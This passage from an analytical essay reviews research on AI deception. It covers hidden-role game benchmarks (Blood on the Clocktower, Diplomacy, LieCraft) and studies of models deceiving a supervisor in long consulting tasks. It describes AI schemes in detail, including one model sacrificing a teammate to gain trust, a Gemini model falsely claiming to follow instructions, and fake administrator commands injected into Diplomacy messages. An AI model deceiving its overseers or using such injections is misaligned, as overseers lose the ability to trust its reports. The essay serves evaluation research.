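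This changes how we should read the main results, because the models there used both memory and step-by-step reasoning by default. Llama won 33 percent of its games as the Fascist there, close to the 36 percent in the matching row here. With neither, it won 55 percent, close to the scripted pair's 59. So some of the weak Fascist play came from the set-up rather than the model. A gap between the two roles remains, since Llama with neither still won 33 points more often as Hitler than as the Fascist.

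Bauer suggests that the model may overthink, or that its long notes crowd out useful information. Training a model to reason is different from asking it to. DeepSeek made R1 Distill by training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of longer reasoning. R1 Distill won 59 percent of its games as the Fascist, while the original Llama won 33 percent under the same conditions.

### Comparisons with people and simple rules

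For comparison, Bauer collected about 1,000 games from a website for experienced Secret Hitler players. These lasted 12.9 rounds on average, while the models' games lasted 7.6 to 8.4. Bauer takes the shorter games as a sign that the models failed to sustain their deception.

I don't think the comparison supports this, if only because most of the human games had seven players, while the other games had five, four of which were scripts.

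The fascist side also won 56 to 69 percent of the short games, nearly always by getting Hitler elected. This is the quick way to win, so a short game is not a sign that deception failed.

In another test, models replayed decisive moments near the end of human games. When the proposed government had the same party make-up as in the original game, a simple scripted player matched the human expert's vote 87 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B matched it 60 percent of the time, random voting 54 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B 46 percent.

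The scripted player always votes yes as a Liberal, but as a Fascist it votes yes only if a teammate is in the proposed government. Nearly every game of Secret Hitler ends just after the players elect a government, so most of the experts in these moments had probably voted yes. A player who almost always votes yes would match them, even without playing like an expert.

Bauer also compared the techniques players used to persuade one another. Llama 3.3 relied more on building alliances and paying compliments as a Fascist, and more on logical arguments as a Liberal. Among humans, the mix of techniques did not differ significantly between roles. In signaling-game terms, the humans pooled while Llama partly separated, which would give an attentive opponent a clue to Llama's role. However, a language model labeled the techniques, and its precision, averaged over the categories, was only about 8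 percent when Bauer checked it against human annotators.

### A Demon and its expendable minion

Blood on the Clocktower is harder than Secret Hitler because every player has a different power and honest players receive some false information. In Patel's November 2026 benchmark, one model played the whole good team and another the whole evil team. The 386 games cost about $20,000. GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026). A lead that size means winning about 92 percent of games.

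In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives a clue about who the evil players are. One of Harper's minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose power keeps helping the evil team after the Baron dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, adding that he was "expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron". The Undertaker is a good character who learns the identity of anyone the group executes.

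Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex. The real Undertaker then learned that Alex had been the Baron, announced it, and concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and kept killing the others at night until evil won.

The plan works because the decisive evidence is true and comes from an honest player. But the evidence only shows that Harper knew who a minion was, which the Demon also knows. Suppose the good players think there is a 30 percent chance that Harper is the Demon, and that a real Investigator would certainly have made this accusation. If they think a Demon would never expose a minion, their suspicion falls to zero. If they think a Demon would do so one time in five, it falls only to about 8 percent. The trick therefore works less well against opponents who expect it.

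A werewolf in an earlier tournament had also sacrificed a teammate to look trustworthy. Here, the teammate proposed its own sacrifice after working out that its death would do the team little harm and that an opponent's power might confirm the story. This plan requires concealment, timing, knowledge of the rules and cooperation at once.

### The Saint's bargain

Patel's other example depends even more on planning. Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. One of the good players, Harper, was the Saint. If the group executes the Saint, evil wins immediately, so good players are very reluctant to execute anyone who claims to be the Saint.

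Halfway through the game, the good players correctly suspected that Jules was the Demon. One of the minions had the power to become the Demon if Jules died, so she supported executing him instead of defending him. She argued that if the game continued after his execution, this would show that Jules hadn't been the Demon and that Harper, who had pushed for the execution, was lying about being the Saint. The group should then execute Harper the next day, she said.

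The Saint called this a "fair deal", and it sounds like one to anyone who assumes that killing the Demon ends the game. The minion knew the game would continue because she would inherit the Demon's role. Jules used his last words to remind the group of the bargain.

A player who only wanted to blend in could have joined the mob too. The minion also gave the others a reason, in advance, to misread an event she knew was coming. GPT-4o-mini couldn't look two rounds ahead in Apple-Banana, where it didn't have to consider any other player's ability.

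Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Patel also says the games reveal limits in current models' long-horizon strategizing and reasoning. We can't tell from the ratings how Astra would do against experienced human players.

### Better liars or better detectives?

Astra's lead might come mostly from catching liars. In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language article about the benchmark, Blanco (2026) reports that OpenAI's advantage lies there. OpenAI's models are more skeptical of isolated evidence when they play the good team, but they are almost equal to Anthropic's on the evil team.

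Still, Astra must also win often as the evil team. If it played each side equally often against Opus 4.6 and won 92 percent overall, it won at least 84 percent of its evil games, even if it never lost as the good team. But that win rate could reflect how easy Opus 4.6 is to fool. Measuring how much lying has improved would require comparing older and newer models as the evil team against the same good team.

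According to Blanco, Astra is 580 points above GPT-5.4 overall, which OpenAI released only six months earlier, in March 2026. That gap corresponds to winning about 97 percent of games.

Another benchmark, Clocktower Radio, reports win rates for good and evil separately. On its leaderboard from around May 2026, Kimi K2.6 came first, winning 76 percent of its games as good and 74 percent as evil. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was only 4 rating points behind, winning 88 percent as good and 58 percent as evil. The two models had played 34 and 26 matches, respectively, so the difference on the evil side could easily be chance.

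Each match consists of two games in which the models swap teams and the roles stay the same, so neither model benefits from a lucky deal. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains that the software also makes the models consider several possible versions of what is going on before they act. This reportedly improved play significantly for all models, even those that already reason on their own. Bauer's Llama got worse when it had to reason step by step, so the kind of reasoning a model is prompted to do may matter. Listing the possibilities is also most obviously useful to the good team, which has to find the true one.

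Teamwork has changed a lot since an earlier, informal experiment with Clocktower, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, models Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025. In the game, the Demon learns three good characters that nobody has, so that the evil team can safely claim to be them. The Demons didn't share this list with their minions unless the prompt advised it, and even then the teams did little beyond what the prompt suggested. Spies, who know everyone's character, wrote what they knew in their notes but never passed it on.

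The players also had trouble with the rules. In one game, a good player invented an exception to a rule, and three teammates repeated it as fact. Dead players can still talk in Clocktower, but the models kept arguing about this until the prompts called dead players "ghosts". The experimenter read only a few dozen games and used different software from Patel's, so we can't measure the improvement. But the minion that planned its own execution played much more skillfully than the earlier Demon that kept its list of safe lies to itself.

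### Diplomacy

Diplomacy has no hidden roles, but everyone's intentions are secret. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe before the First World War, and the first to hold 18 wins. The players negotiate and then submit their orders at the same time, so they have to decide whom to trust before they see anyone move.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had models from 2024 and 2025 each play France in 20 games. The other six powers were copies of Devstral-Small (Mistral, July 2025), which has 24 billion parameters. The software did much of the state tracking by describing the surroundings of every unit, listing the legal moves and keeping a private diary for each player. Even so, between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid.

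Larger models scored higher at Diplomacy on average, and those with 24 billion parameters scored lowest, although the margins of error overlap. The scores reward survival, supply centers and early wins. Models that are good at Diplomacy also tend to be good in general, since their scores have a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which chatbot gives the better answer.

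The smaller models' main problem was passivity. Mistral-Small, which also has 24 billion parameters, ordered its units to stay put 59 percent of the time. After Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to tell it to attack, this fell to 24 percent. With the same kind of prompt, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 of 10 games as France to winning 9 of 10. Ten games is a small sample, but if the prompt made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2 percent of the time. Since the new instructions were about attacking rather than lying, these models had evidently been losing for reasons unrelated to deception.

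The study also looked for betrayal by having two copies of GPT-4o pick out the promises that four of the models made as France and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent. All four models broke about 60 to 78 percent of their promises to attack together or support another power's units, but fewer than half of their promises not to attack or interfere.

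Duffy and colleagues think the models understood strategic trade-offs, because they broke the promises that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that the models often stayed put or submitted invalid orders, which would produce the same pattern without any intent to betray. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correct order at the right moment, and the judges counted failures to act as broken promises. The judges also looked only one set of orders ahead, so we can't tell from the data whether a model had timed a betrayal over several turns.

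We can learn more about timing by comparing the two best models. When nobody could send messages, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on average. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. o3 was also unusually popular for such a large power. Duffy and colleagues suggest that its good relationships held it back, because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 had earned the trust it needed to gain from betraying them, but didn't use it.

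### Frontier models and small models

Astra's and Opus 5.5's games show that frontier models can now combine concealment, timing, state tracking and teamwork in a long game. A few examples are enough to show that something is possible, and either scheme would be hard to produce by accident.

It is harder to show that small models still can't do this. Most of the models that struggled in Secret Hitler and Diplomacy had at least 12 billion parameters, which is more than usually counts as small. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human experts less often than random votes did, in a test that favored players who vote yes. If larger models had this much trouble, smaller ones of the same generation presumably would have had more. But all of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and a 12-billion-parameter model from late 2026 may be more capable.

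Results also depend on the prompt. Devstral-Small won 9 out of 10 games once it was told to attack, so a poor result with a plain prompt doesn't show the best a model of that size can do. A win rate against weak opponents also doesn't show that the model can deceive. In a separate Diplomacy experiment, lies persuaded powers played by Mistral-Small to stop regarding the liar as an enemy 11 percent of the time. Inserting a fake administrator command into the message worked 31 percent of the time and required no consistent story or plan.

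## Is combining the skills harder than each skill alone?

GPT-4o-mini survived three-quarters of its Carrot-Parsnip games but kept losing Apple-Banana, which has much the same vote but also requires a short plan. At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

The simplest explanation is that planning is hard for small models whether or not they have to lie. If so, GPT-4o-mini should play Apple-Banana about as badly when everyone knows who the Banana is, and do well when someone else supplies the plan.

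The gap could also arise because a deceiver has to hide well, choose the right moves and keep track of the game, and failing at any of these can lose the game. A model that is fairly good at each skill will often fail at one of them. Its success rate in the full game should then be about the product of its success rates in the separate skills.

Or hiding and planning may interfere with each other, as when a habit of blending in keeps a player from making the winning move. If so, the success rate should be lower than the product of the success rates for each skill alone. Players should also tend to hide for too long, whereas poor planning could just as easily make them act too early. GPT-4o-mini made both mistakes, but at first it mostly acted too early, so this kind of interference can explain only part of the gap.

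### How small errors multiply

Suppose a Banana survives the elimination vote 75 percent of the time and must also cast all five scoring votes correctly. If each vote is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the Banana wins with probability

0.75 · p⁵.

| Reliability per vote | Games won |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 71% |

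Raising a model's reliability on single votes from 50 to 60 percent adds about 3 percentage points to its win rate, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds about 20. Someone who tested one model at 60 percent reliability and its successor at 90 might conclude that the new model had learned to plan a deception, when it had only become more reliable on single votes.

The effect is stronger in longer games. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how long a task a model can complete with probability s, if each step is right with probability p and no error can be repaired:

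H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 percent the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9 percent about 693, so smaller and smaller gains in reliability each make the feasible task about ten times longer. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5's confusion in Secret Hitler to GPT-6 Astra's schemes in Blood on the Clocktower could therefore come partly from a modest gain in reliability, which requires no new skill at deception.

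The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that mistakes can't be repaired. None of this is quite true in a game. A spy who makes a clumsy remark can sometimes explain it away later, which makes long games easier than the formula implies. But research on long tasks has found other departures from these assumptions that make long tasks harder.

### Long tasks with nothing to hide

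Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a plan they are given. The model gets a dictionary that lists a number for each of many common words. On each turn, it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent on every turn, it would have done so 86 percent of the time.

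The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because the text got longer and partly because earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors at turn 100, and so did very large models. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

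A small model can therefore fail in a long game even if it has a good plan and nothing to hide. This explains less about Apple-Banana, because that game has only five scoring votes and GPT-4o-mini had to find the plan itself.

Errors also cluster on a few steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning method for a puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap places. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer often didn't help, because the model kept making the same mistake. Having o4-mini work out the next eight moves whenever its answers disagreed raised its success rate from 0 to 76 percent on puzzles with 13 checkers in each group.

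Apple-Banana seems to have hard steps of this kind, namely the votes before the elimination and the one just after it. Suppose a Banana casts four votes correctly 99 percent of the time but gets round 4 right only 40 percent of the time. Its average reliability of 87 percent would suggest a win rate of 38 percent, but it actually wins 29 percent. A model like this needs to look ahead in round 4 rather than become more reliable in general.

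Pushkin and Abbé also discuss the compositionality gap, the difference between a model's success rate at a combined task and the product of its success rates at the parts. This gap distinguishes success rates that simply multiply from skills that interfere with each other. Earlier researchers found such gaps in mathematics and in questions that combine two facts, and the gaps were no smaller in larger models. Combining skills can evidently reduce success more than multiplication predicts, even in tasks that don't involve lying. A gap in a hidden-role game would therefore not show, on its own, that concealment was the cause.

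*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a clear example of interference without lying. Serval had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers, and notice whether it had seen the record before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were affected much less, if at all. Inserting a list of the records already seen also broke the count in every run, even though the model could use the list to notice repeats. An exact reminder of the count prevented the errors despite the irrelevant text.

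In another test, Serval made one count in the model's own record ten too high. Without a reminder, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

Both results could matter in a hidden-role game. A liar who has claimed to be in Storage must maintain that claim through a lot of talk from other players. A spy that has only cooperated so far may keep cooperating simply because that continues the pattern. This would look like a habit of blending in, even if the model had no special difficulty with deception. But this is only an analogy, drawn from one 8-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first.

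### An experiment that would decide

The best test would be to play the same game in four versions, with or without a secret role and with or without the need to plan over several rounds. Apple-Banana is easy to adapt for this. When the role is public, a die can replace the elimination vote, as suggested earlier. In the versions without planning, software casts the Banana's five scoring votes correctly, so the model only has to talk and take part in the elimination vote. In all versions, a Banana that votes Banana before round 3 is out, and software casts the Apples' scoring votes so that their mistakes don't affect the result.

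Here are some invented win rates for the Banana.

| | Software casts the votes | The model casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Role is public | 80% | 32% |
| Role is secret | 75% | ? |

If hiding and planning don't affect each other, the missing win rate, for games that require both, should be 75 × 32/80, or 30 percent. A much lower rate would mean that they interfere. With these figures, planning would explain most of the gap, because the win rate already falls from 80 to 32 percent when there is nothing to hide. If secrecy alone also caused a large drop, the gap would come mainly from the two drops compounding. These explanations are compatible and differ only in how much of the loss comes from each skill.

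The test needs a fair number of games because the prediction itself is uncertain. With 50 games per version, the combined win rate would have to fall about 18 points below the predicted 30 percent for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 300 games, 7 points would be enough. Playing 300 games per version is affordable. A game of *Carrot-Parsnip* cost two or three cents with GPT-4o-mini, and Apple-Banana cost three to five times as much. The die determines the result of one version in advance, so only the other three need to be played, at a total cost of at most about 135 dollars.

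A good experiment would also include an extra task that involves no deception. For example, the Banana's role could be public, but it would have to avoid a certain word in all its messages. If this task hurt its voting as much as keeping its role secret did, the problem would be doing two things at once.

No published study seems to have run all four versions. Apart Research's study of So Long Sucker comes fairly close, because it varied both the length of the game and whether players could talk. Lengthening the game from 3 chips to 7 multiplied Gemini's odds of winning (wins divided by losses) by about 23 in silent games and 17 in talking ones. There is no clear sign that talking and length interact, but both figures are very rough because there were only ten long games of each kind. So Long Sucker also has no hidden roles, and players who can talk don't have to lie. Duffy and colleagues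 compared Diplomacy with and without messages but didn't vary how much planning it required.

### SocialGrid

The closest test with hidden roles is *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a game modeled on Among Us with an optional planning aid. Players walk around a grid of rooms, and the aid suggests the best next step towards a task. In games without impostors, GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model tested, completed about half of its tasks without the aid and all of them with it. The other models also improved substantially.

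Then six models with 14 to 120 billion parameters played against one another with the aid on, in games with five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates voted for an impostor 29.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random votes. Llama 3.1 70B was the best detector at 32 percent, and Gemma 3 27B was the worst at 26 percent.

The aid apparently didn't improve detection, as it should have if the crewmates were good at spotting impostors but too busy finding their way around. Shindo and colleagues also increased the number of rooms from 4 to 16, which made the tasks harder but left detection accuracy at about 33 percent. They take this as confirmation that navigation doesn't limit detection. But accuracy was already at chance and had little room to fall, so the comparison can't show whether the two skills interfere with each other.

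The chance baseline also assumes that all seven players are alive, so it may be too low. After two murders, each surviving crewmate has four others to choose from, two of them impostors, so random votes would be right half the time. The crewmates may therefore have done considerably worse than chance, possibly because they trusted impostors who appeared to be working on tasks.

SocialGrid is much less informative about lying. Players don't talk before they vote, so an impostor never has to invent or remember an alibi and can mislead others only by how it moves. The aid finds routes but doesn't plan the deception, since it doesn't advise an impostor on when to kill or act innocent. Detection accuracy depends on the crewmates as well as the impostor, and the study has no direct measure of how much an impostor changed the crewmates' beliefs.

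The impostors won about 93 percent of games, but this doesn't show that they deceive well. Shindo and colleagues attribute most of the imbalance to crewmates running out of time, and acknowledge that settings such as the waiting time between kills may favor the impostors.

### Misread rules and weak opponents

Some of the gap between simple and complex games may come from ordinary confusion, like that of the Apples who voted Banana. When Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, tried models of up to 20 billion parameters in a new hidden-role game, they found that such models struggled to play, sometimes shouting "I AM A DEFECTOR!" That could be a failure to deceive, but the model may also not have understood that the role was secret. (Size isn't everything here, because Gemma 3 12B did take part in the full study and ranked above the 27-billion-parameter version.)

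A short quiz before each game would help show whether a model understands the rules. If a Banana correctly answers "Can anyone be eliminated after round 3?" but still votes Apple in round 4 to avoid suspicion, it understood the rule but failed to use it.

Weak opponents can also exaggerate the gap by making hiding look easy. If a Banana survived only as often as cheap Parsnips did against Grok, it would win just 22 percent of games even with perfect planning, and hiding would be the bottleneck. In So Long Sucker, one person who played against the models told Jerade that Kimi K2 kept hallucinating who had which chips and claimed that players had been eliminated when everyone was still in the game. Jerade agreed that Kimi struggled to keep track, so some of Gemini's success in long games may come from playing against a confused opponent.

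### Would the models rather not lie?

A model might also play a deceiver badly because it is reluctant to deceive. The designer of *Carrot-Parsnip* saw very little objection from models to lying within the game, but several teams in the MindGames contest reported reluctance.

LieCraft separates willingness to deceive from skill at deceiving by letting players choose their role. Five players go through three missions, and before each one, each player secretly chooses to be a Cooperator or a Defector. In each of up to five events, every player secretly plays a card that may help or harm the mission. A lone Defector who completes the mission gets a bonus for playing at least three harmful cards without being identified by the Cooperators. Cooperators sometimes get a bad hand and have to play harmful cards too, so a Defector can use a bad hand as an excuse, but not too often.

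Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models and ten themes, including hospitals, insurance and policing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20 percent. Yet Claude was the most successful Defector when it took that role, winning nearly half the time, and Gemini was less effective. This suggests that a model can be good at deceiving even if it rarely chooses to do so.

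However, Claude's record probably rests on only around 50 missions in which it defected. More than nine-tenths of these must have come from two themes, a fantasy adventure and a criminal job. The criminal theme reverses the usual ethics, since defecting there seems to mean helping the police. Claude almost never defected in the hospital or insurance themes, so we can't tell how well it would have deceived there.

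Olson and colleagues also tested open models after editing their weights to reduce refusals. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, with smaller changes for Qwen and Llama, but the edited models were worse at achieving their goals. If reluctance had been the main obstacle, they should have improved. This isn't conclusive, because editing a model's weights may damage its other abilities.

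Willingness to deceive also varies too much between games for a study to measure it in one game and subtract its effect from the results of another. Shi and colleagues found that the same model kept all of its public announcements in one game and broke nearly all of them in another. A study comparing a simple game with a complex one should therefore measure willingness in both.

### Deception in ordinary tasks

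Hidden-role games reward players for deceiving one another. Two ICLR 2026 papers test whether language models deceive in tasks where nobody asks them to.

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup. Another model supervised the work, gave feedback and recorded how much it trusted the consultant. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money, added pressure. Afterwards, an auditing model read the whole record and marked the deceptive parts. The share of interactions it flagged ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. In a separate test of two models, deception became more common as pressure rose, although GPT-4o's rate fell again at the highest level.

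Xu and colleagues argue that short tests miss much of this deception. GPT-4o deceived in 64 percent of interactions in their study, compared with 29 percent on a single-turn test, but the two tests differ in far more than length. A comparison within the study is more informative, because an auditor that could read the whole record found only 7.1 percent more cases than one that saw just the step after each event. So most of the deception was visible in a single step and didn't depend on a long plan.

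The deception was also poor strategy. The more a model deceived, the less the supervisor trusted it, whereas someone planning a betrayal would try to build trust first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, repeatedly ignored a request to cite its sources in a certain way while saying it had "internalized" the requirement, a claim the supervisor could easily check. Making many false statements is not the same as being good at long-term deception, since GPT-OSS 120B deceived in 76 percent of interactions but its performance had collapsed in the long games of So Long Sucker.

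A false statement may not serve any goal. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, GPT-5.4 agents with fully aligned goals sent deceptive messages more often than competing agents did (29 versus 22 percent). If the messages were mostly part of a plan to win, we would expect the competing agents to send them more often.

The other ICLR paper, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025), used logic puzzles called Contact Searching Questions. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. In some puzzles, one link is missing. The model then gets an easier question about a shorter part of the chain with the same missing link. If it gets the long question wrong and the short one right, Wu and colleagues count this as a sign that it knew the correct answer to the long one. A second score measures whether the model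 leans towards saying that people are connected or that they aren't.

One study tested 16 models on puzzles with 3 to 80 people. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to contradict themselves at about 20 people, while the weaker Phi-4 did so at 5. On very long chains, the weaker models' scores fell again because they started guessing.

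Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone can establish deception, since a model might be unable to solve the long puzzle, but they argue that high values of both are strong evidence of it. I don't think this follows. Suppose a model finds the gap in a long chain 30 percent of the time, otherwise assumes that the chain is complete, and always answers the short question correctly. It will contradict itself in 70 percent of the puzzles with a missing link and lean heavily towards "connected", so both scores will be high even though the model has only overlooked the gap. The study also asked each question in a reversed form, which corrects for a preference for the word "yes" but not for the assumption that the chain is complete.

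The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-235B-A22B marked a link as "given" although the facts didn't include it, then concluded that everyone was connected. It may have invented the link to justify its answer, or it may have lost track of a long list.

This makes it risky to apply results from games to ordinary work, or vice versa. In the games, greater difficulty often made deception fail, but in these puzzles it produced more answers that Wu and colleagues count as deceptive. The two findings are compatible, because a model facing a task that is too hard for it can easily say more false things while getting worse at choosing falsehoods that would help it.
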